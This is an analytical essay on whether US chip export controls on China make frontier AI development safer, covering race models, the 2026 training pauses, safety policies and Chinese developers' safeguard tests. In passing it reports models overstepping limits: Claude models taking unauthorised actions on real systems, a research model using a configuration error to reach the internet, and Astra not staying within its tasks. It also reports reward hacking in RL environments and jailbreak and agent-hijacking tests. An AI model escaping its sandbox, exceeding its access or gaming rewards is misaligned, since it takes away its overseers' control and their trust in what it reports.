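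RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable once the cost of a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference between their result and Tan's own to timing. The RAND players choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and assume the other will continue. The expected cost of disaster cancels out in Tan's model, and this seems to depend on that assumption. If a player's own pause makes disaster less likely, as in Roussel's model, the expected cost is no longer the same for racing and pausing. Tan's result is a warning about what happens when neither government still believes the other could pause.

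Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize so that coming second matters less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies prize-sharing between firms using Armstrong's model, where enmity is how bad a firm considers a rival's win compared with a disaster. An offer between states to share the benefits of AI would also reduce enmity. A government could make that offer while denying China chips, though Beijing might then find it hard to believe.

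### A leader that can stop and start

In the models above, each player chooses its level of safety only once, or is already committed to racing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two players change speed at any time. The players are profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once it passes that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. The danger generally rises, and never falls, as capability pulls further ahead of safety. Each firm earns more as it advances and less as its rival does.

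In one possible pattern of play, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races the whole time. When the two are level, both hold back, unless capability is already so far beyond safety that they would lose too much by waiting.

Evenly matched rivals can hold back because neither gains much by speeding up. Each knows the other would do the same, and both would then face the disaster. This counts against Anthropic's assumption that a neck-and-neck race must be the dangerous kind, but the restraint lasts only if racing is dangerous enough. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half the top speed, and the danger of racing, expressed as a single rate, is 0.9. When that rate is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may keep holding back or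 keep racing, depending on what each expects of the other. Below 0.5, they would not hold back together indefinitely, and above 1, unrestrained racing by both would no longer be a stable outcome.

In that example, the leader is at the safe level and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the speed of safety research and the rival does the same after catching up, the leader earns 0.370 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.345 from racing. But if the rival would keep racing after catching up, slowing down first earns the leader only 0.340, so it races.

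A longer lead can make this leader less willing to slow down. With the same numbers, slowing at once beats racing forever only if the lead is less than about 0.29. A firm that lets its rival catch up loses the extra profits it earns from being ahead, and a longer lead means more profits to lose. But if racing is dangerous enough, above a rate of 1 in the example, a leader at the safe level prefers slowing to racing forever, whatever its lead. In Armstrong's model, a longer lead has the opposite effect because the only payoff is a single prize at the end. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits AI companies better, since they earn revenue throughout the race. A single prize may better describe the race between two governments that care mainly about who gets decisive military power.

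Chip denial could also help in a way that the model rules out by giving both firms the same top speed. If a chip shortage kept the follower slower than safety research, the leader could slow to the speed of safety research and never be caught, so it would no longer have to choose between safety and its lead. Dario Amodei is asking for roughly this. It would require either faster safety research or far tighter controls than today's, since Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier.

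Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can't see each other's new models until they are deployed. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, a firm that races in secret for six months gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, a long enough delay makes racing in secret worthwhile. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Chip export controls may lengthen it on the Chinese side, because smugglers and their customers hide how much compute a developer has.

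Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about a rival was dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found the opposite. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model make a single decision, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh model a continuing race, where each firm can also watch for cheating and respond to it, which makes a promise to hold back more believable.

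Fudenberg and Koh describe *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, as a study of a race in which waiting lets players learn more before they use a risky technology. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, studies safety investment when players don't fully know each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite it to support their finding that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are level.

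### Rivals in the same country

Armstrong's formula uses the gap between the first team and the second, and today the second team is probably American too. Suppose the leading American developer is 0.3 ahead of a Chinese follower whose enmity is 0.5. If that follower were the only rival, the leader could have a safety level of up to 0.6. An American rival only 0.02 behind, even with an enmity of just 0.1, lowers that limit to 0.2. Export controls that widen the Chinese gap to 0.4 then have no effect on the leader's safety, because the American rival still sets the limit.

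*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between labs in one country, with no foreign rivals, so it shows what competition would remain if chip denial worked perfectly. Several labs develop AI at the same time, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. A faster lab gets its rewards sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. If there are three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

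Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the same limit on the share of compute they spend on research, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If only one lab slowed that much, its rivals would slow only a little, and the chance would be 57%.

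Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose that speed, so these numbers are assumptions rather than findings. The useful part is the comparison between a race and a common rule, which also depends on how fast Gan assumes safety research reduces the danger. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%.

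Gan also calculates that the best common rule delaying the labs by no more than 12 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is a rough estimate of how much a 12-month lead over China would reduce the risk if American developers used all of it to delay under a binding rule. In this model, the lead would reduce the risk only with such a rule, and 12 months is longer than any of the 2026 measurements of the lead. Reducing the number of racing labs from three to two would lower the chance almost as far, to 53%, without relying on the export controls.

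Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign developers would get the findings too, as Gan points out. Secrecy therefore protects the American lead over China, but it also gives American labs a reason to race each other.

### An experiment with people

Models assume players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. In each round, each member of a pair chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

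The experiment didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

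Position mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Being further ahead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

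Chip controls widen the American lead, so these results suggest that the controls might make American developers more cautious and Chinese developers more reckless. American developers could then imitate the Chinese ones and become more reckless too. But in this game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and players could not hold each other back, so they had no grievance to act on.

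### How well the models fit chip denial

In all the theoretical models, disaster is an accident with AI. None of them includes misuse or lets a competitor that falls behind respond by sabotaging a data centre or blockading Taiwan. The models can therefore support claims about corner-cutting, but not the claim that denying China chips makes the race less dangerous overall.

Race models also differ on who can cause an accident. In the models of Armstrong and Roussel, only the winner's AI can fail, so a follower that takes no precautions does no harm if it loses. If Chinese developers would finish their own system a few months after the winner, this assumption makes denying them chips look better than it should.

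In the worked example, the follower's safety when the cuts stop is 0.3. If both teams complete their systems and either can cause a disaster, the chance that neither does is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If denial widens the gap to 0.4 and leaves enmity unchanged, the two safety levels become 0.8 and 0.4, and the chance rises to 32%. If enmity also rises to 0.8, they become 0.5 and 0.1, and the chance falls to 5%. Denial's possible benefit and harm are both proportionally larger when the follower's system also counts. Supporters of denial can reply that a leader with a safe superintelligence could stop an unsafe one from doing much damage. That may be true, depending on what the leader's system can do and how long it has to prepare.

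The most serious mismatch is that Armstrong's model treats enmity as a fixed number, and Roussel's does the same with the winner's advantage. Critics of the controls think that denying China chips itself raises enmity, so a model that holds enmity constant while the gap grows leaves out their main objection. The worked example includes this change only by using a new value chosen by hand. Game theory can't establish how far denial has made Beijing more hostile, which is an empirical question.

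Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something policy can change. They suggest building trust between nations, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging rival projects and agreeing on common aims. Withholding chips is close to the opposite of sharing technology, so a government that does it to widen its lead would have to keep enmity down some other way.

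## Has the lead been spent on safety?

The safety case for denying China chips depends on American developers or the US government using a lead to be more careful, and the events of 2026 offer a first chance to check whether they will. American developers stopped parts of their work several times that year, mostly for a few weeks and mostly after something had gone wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

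Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for completing them. Many of the tasks involve running code, so a model can do real damage if it escapes its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in.

| Developer | What it stopped | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Flawed tasks that rewarded cheating |
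| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and a new model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model's access to the internet |

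OpenAI announced the summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was worried about the Hugging Face attack and about Astra, a forthcoming model that might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that it would release Astra soon.

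These pauses were partial. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Still, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covered.

The September pause was shorter but broader. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. During the pause, it had AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,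 which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic told Axios that the summer pause gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

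About two weeks before that disclosure, Anthropic had maintained that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Companies have probably been more cautious than the public record shows, because they don't announce everything they delay.

### Did the lead over China make the pauses possible?

In their posts about the summer pauses, both companies gave incidents, faulty safeguards and what their models could do as reasons, and neither mentioned China. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested to Axios that OpenAI had another motive, arguing that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

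A supporter of the controls can reply that a company may benefit from a lead without mentioning it. OpenAI might have hesitated to stop training if a Chinese developer had been level with it. But its two pauses in RL training lasted 25 days in total. Even if the pauses had stopped all progress, they would have used about a tenth to a fifth of a four-to-eight-month lead, and a two-month lead would have been long enough for both.

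The timing doesn't fit the premise well either. The American lead in hacking was shorter in mid-2026 than through most of 2025, yet the pauses came in 2026. This suggests that frightening behaviour by models influenced the companies more than their distance from China did. It doesn't show that a shorter lead makes companies careful, because models also became more dangerous over that period.

Some people in the industry wanted a more deliberate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they had asked Washington to help plan one. Over 1,300 employees of frontier developers eventually signed their "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the letter called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories were asking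 for a way to slow down together with other countries rather than use up a lead over them.

After Dario Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Endorsements are easy to give, but Anthropic and OpenAI went further by promising outside evaluators access much like an employee's. That access would help outsiders verify a slowdown, but it wouldn't by itself slow AI development.

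Amodei connected slowing down with the US lead, but he treated that lead as something to protect. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

By the end of November, Anthropic had adopted or announced two planned delays: an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help develop later ones, and a six-week delay to a pretraining run. These are better evidence for the premise than pauses after accidents, but they are small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that keeping the waiting period throughout the automation of AI research would delay full automation by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only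 two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

### What Anthropic promises to do with a lead

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, whether or not it had a lead. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them.

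Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic says in an appendix what it will do if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as long as necessary to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

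This is a written promise to spend a lead on safety, so it supports the premise. But the promise applies only to a lead over every competitor. Export controls could hold back every Chinese developer and still not trigger it if OpenAI or Google was close behind.

The controls could matter more under another commitment in the appendix. Anthropic says it will match or exceed its competitors' precautions, delaying its own models if necessary, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. The commitment would not apply if a Chinese developer near the frontier couldn't make that argument. If the controls kept that developer further behind, the commitment could apply, provided the American competitors could all make the argument.

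Anthropic can also change these promises. An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the new policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise its commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

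### What Washington does with a lead

In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and gave its lead as a reason, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that some people said two years. He also cited the lead as a reason not to share with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

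Trump claimed a lead of one to two years, which is much longer than the measured lead but matches what Anthropic hopes tighter controls will produce by 2028. A president acts on the lead he thinks he has, and Trump refused to slow down even though he believed the United States already had the extra time that supporters of the controls want. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a long lead would make Washington more cautious.

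This tests only one president, and another president, or a Congress alarmed by an accident, might decide differently. Trump also didn't reject all cooperation, since the two governments agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. But he is in charge of the export controls and does not share the safety argument for them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

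### The nearest rival is American

An American developer that wants to slow down has to worry first about other American developers, which export controls on China do not slow. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it and Anthropic were both expected to go public, and Axios suggested that their different approaches to safety could put them on different release schedules. Freedman expected the length of efforts like this pause to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

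Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days later, according to AFP. The timing is consistent with each company scheduling its releases around the other's, but two dates don't prove that, nor do they show that either company skipped a test.

Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single developer would accomplish little. According to Fudan University's summary of a report Anthropic published in June, the developer would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. Anthropic therefore wanted any pause to include well-resourced developers in several countries, which in practice means the United States and China.

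Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will accept a delay of a few weeks with a strong domestic rival close by, but nobody has yet tested whether it would accept several months.

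A law could slow every American developer at once, and a long lead over China would make such a law safer to pass. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with Beijing to regulate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also suggests that the country has room to slow down. He puts the American compute advantage at nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. One objection he considers is that export controls might fail during a slowdown.

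The controls could make a difference under Amodei's proposed legislation, which would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay could use up much or all of the measured US lead. Without the two to six months that the controls plausibly add to that lead, the United States might lose it or fall behind.

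That law is still a proposal, and Lifland doesn't think a domestic slowdown would be enough. He believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

### What safety rules cost

Most of the safety rules American lawmakers have considered would reduce the US lead far less than a general slowdown would. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate their effect on the race, looking mainly at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Broadly, these would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

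Alexander started with the budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. That is at most about 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion he guessed it would cost to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. With that 2% taken off, a tenfold compute advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

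If training runs grow fivefold a year, the formula used earlier to turn compute into months can turn these costs into time:

| Added cost | Tenfold advantage becomes | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | About 5 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | About 3 weeks |
| 20% | 8.3 | About 6 weeks |
| Ten measures costing 10% each | 3.9 | About 7 months |

Alexander raises the 10% cases himself and concedes that ten such measures could change who wins a close race. The 20% row is a deliberately high estimate based on OpenAI's monitoring. It assumes every American developer would have that overhead on all its compute, although OpenAI's figure applies only to the activity it monitors.

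Alexander's estimate is a good answer to the claim that rules like SB 53 would let China win. It also weakens the case for denying China chips to make room for safety. If the rules delay American companies by five days, a four-month lead is already more than twenty times as long as the delay, so a longer lead isn't needed. Something else must be holding back further safety rules, such as competition between American companies or a government that doesn't want them.

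Some safety work could even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that secure data centres both contain hostile AI systems and keep out Chinese spies. Anthropic's security drive in the spring reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding its models' parameters, which should make the models harder to steal and easier to control.

A longer lead matters most for measures that would take more than a few weeks but less than the longest lead the controls could produce. Amodei's waiting period and the extra year or two he wants for alignment research both fall in that range. If Lifland is right that the work will take many years, even the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would be too short.

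### What would confirm the premise

A delay of several months that a developer or the government justified by the lead over China would clearly support the premise. A law that slowed all American developers would be better evidence, particularly if legislators who had feared losing to China voted for it because the lead had grown. A company that cut a pause short because a Chinese model had caught up would also support the premise, since it would show that the lead had made the pause possible.

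The 2026 record contains none of these, but 2027 may be a better test. If the November restrictions on rented chips delay the next large models from Z.ai and Moonshot, as insiders expect, the American lead should grow. People who think a lead lets developers be more careful should then expect Anthropic to extend its 14-day waiting period, other developers to adopt one, or Congress to require one. If American companies instead keep releasing models as fast as before, the controls will have helped them stay ahead without making them more careful.

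## Does scarce compute weaken safety work at Chinese developers?

Critics of export controls worry that a Chinese developer short of chips will devote them to catching up and do too little safety work. Chinese developers do publish less about safety than the leading American ones, and their models refuse fewer dangerous requests in most tests. But a lack of chips may not be the cause, and if it isn't, selling China more chips won't make its models safer.

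### What Chinese developers do about safety

As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, according to Anthropic. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek apparently did no safety testing before it released V3.2, which it placed only slightly behind the best American models.

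The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On its scale, 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ |
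| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

None of the three Chinese developers had published a full safety framework, which sets out the risks a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai was more open than the other two and was the only one to answer the institute's survey. The index relies mainly on public information, which makes it hard to distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it.

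Voluntary promises have had limited effect. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's international commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

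The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese ratings largely reflect state regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. That regulation first focused on content, and official interest in loss of control is recent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in late 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. It also reported that by September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about both loss of control and biological risks.

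Some companies also became more careful that autumn. Concordia AI reports that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that Moonshot curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and that DeepSeek worked on stopping AI agents from cheating on their tasks. ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, but the duties listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) are mostly collecting, cleaning and checking training data.

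### How the models behave in tests

In a test that Anthropic cites, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gave models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests far more often than leading American models.

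CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

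CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and it resisted new ones for longer than other open-weight models did. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or agent security.

CAISI tested the models' safeguards under somewhat different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate programs that block dangerous requests, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service. The comparison could therefore be unfair as a measure of Z.ai's care as a company, but it is a reasonable way to judge the danger of misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without filters.

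CAISI's parent department runs the export controls, so supporting evidence from a Chinese tester is useful. CAICT, a Chinese tester, found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

### Where the compute goes

Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American compute might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) reports that people at Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) hold similar views.

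If developers serve customers first, a compute shortage cuts research compute by a larger proportion than total compute. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research, while a Chinese developer has 10 and uses 8 to serve customers. The Chinese developer has 2 units left for all its research, including safety, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 25-fold gap in research compute. But Lin was comparing research with customer service, so his remark doesn't show how Alibaba divides its research compute between safety and capability.

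DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently discussed priorities in a four-hour meeting with investors. Fortune (2026) reports that a transcript leaked in July 2026, but that Bloomberg had not verified it. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000.

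Liang blames chips for only some of DeepSeek's limits. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says that exploratory research needs few chips and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data. He thinks time, rather than money or chips, limits the supply of good labelled data. He also says that better post-training could reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up, but that fixing it isn't a priority. If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek is leaving at least one known fault alone because it puts other work first.

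Many safety tests also take little computing power or money. Trying 30 jailbreaks on 30 requests takes 900 answers, a trivial amount of computing for a company that runs a popular chatbot. Scott Alexander allowed $25 million for a large company's safety testing, which is less than 0.4% of the $7 billion DeepSeek raised in its first financing round. So a chip shortage can't explain why a developer doesn't run basic tests or publish the results.

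Safeguards that run all the time use more compute than tests do. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it covered. Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July because demand for Kimi K3 was straining its chip supply. If it had to add the same monitoring to everything it served, with the same chips, it could serve about a sixth less. Scarcity is therefore a more convincing explanation for missing continuous safeguards than for missing tests. AI agents that work for hours without supervision will need more monitoring.

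### Open weights and distillation

A shortage of chips might also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' parameters. Other people can then run the models on their own chips, so a developer can spread a model without having enough chips to serve every user. This form of release is the hardest to guard against misuse.

Companies also have other good reasons to publish models. Many Chinese companies release open weights to win users, who like models that are cheap and easy to adapt, Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Serving customers can also be profitable. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek, in an analysis published in February 2025, put R1's income from paid access at about $562,000 a day, with a profit margin of 545%. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs the published model itself.

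Meta had plenty of chips and still released its Llama models openly, and they were the standard open models until Alibaba's Qwen overtook them. In May 2026, Anthropic observed that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, even though chips were still scarce. Two months later, Moonshot and Alibaba both announced large new open-weight models. Scarcity may make open release more attractive, but companies clearly release open models without it too, and they can change their policy while the shortage continues.

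A developer short of compute may also turn to distillation, which means training its own model on an American model's answers. It can keep the useful answers and discard the refusals, and it can't copy the separate programs that American companies use to block dangerous requests. Distillation therefore makes it easy to build a model with much of the original's skill but weak safeguards. The developer could still keep the refusals, or add its own safety training afterwards.

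### Slower arrival at dangerous capability

A chip shortage can also reduce danger by delaying models that could do serious harm. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in the British and American governments' simulated attack on a company network, six fewer than Kimi K3 and far fewer than the leading American models.

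The delay is short. The testers still judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had directed it and given it initial access. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as an American model released in February. If the controls account for two to six months of the American lead, they give defenders roughly that much longer to fix their software before a comparable open-weight model appears.

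For misuse, that delay may matter more than the quality of the safeguards, because a skilled criminal can remove even strong refusals from an open-weight model but can't use a model that doesn't exist yet. So even if scarce compute somewhat weakened Chinese safeguards, the controls could still reduce misuse overall.

Loss of control is different, because most operators want their AI systems to stay under control and have no reason to remove the safeguards. Careful alignment work therefore protects everyone. If scarce compute leads a developer to do less alignment work, its systems could become dangerous at a lower level of capability, which would offset some of the benefit of reaching each level later.

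### Do developers with more chips do better?

Some developers with plenty of compute also do poorly on safety, which suggests that scarcity is not the main cause of weak safety work. In July 2026, according to Transformer, Meta was discussing leasing compute to Anthropic, and xAI was reportedly in talks to supply several billion dollars' worth to the Defense Department. Both companies apparently had compute to spare, yet Meta's overall grade in the AI Safety Index was a D+ and xAI's was an F. xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba.

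Mistral came last, although the American controls on China don't target it, so its score doesn't fit the view that export controls separate careless developers from careful ones. The score does fit the view that a lack of money and compute hurts safety work, because Mistral is much smaller than the leading American developers. The Future of Life Institute also criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI.

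Safety scores within China don't closely follow the supply of chips either. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, or roughly 170 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, though some of the money will pay for computing that Alibaba sells to others. Yet the two companies' safety scores are almost identical. DeepSeek scored about half as high, although Liang reportedly told investors that it needed Huawei's chips less than bigger companies did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". With only three Chinese companies in the index, other differences between them could easily hide a real effect of scarcity.

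Comparing Chinese practice before and after the first controls, in October 2022, is weak evidence of their effect on safety work. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, so Chinese developers had few comparable products to test before the controls. The controls didn't stop safety research, however. In the spring of 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

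Those papers show growing interest among researchers, but they are weak evidence of what companies do. A university or a state-backed laboratory can publish a study of deceptive AI while a developer releases its next model untested. The research might also have grown faster with more chips.

### Other explanations

Attitudes probably explain part of the difference. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited several Chinese developers in the spring of 2026 and found that concerns about how models should behave did not shape their research as they do in the West, according to a summary in bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026). He saw six organisations in 36 hours, so this is only an impression. It is consistent with job advertisements, though. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly advertise for people to improve their models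 or build products on them.

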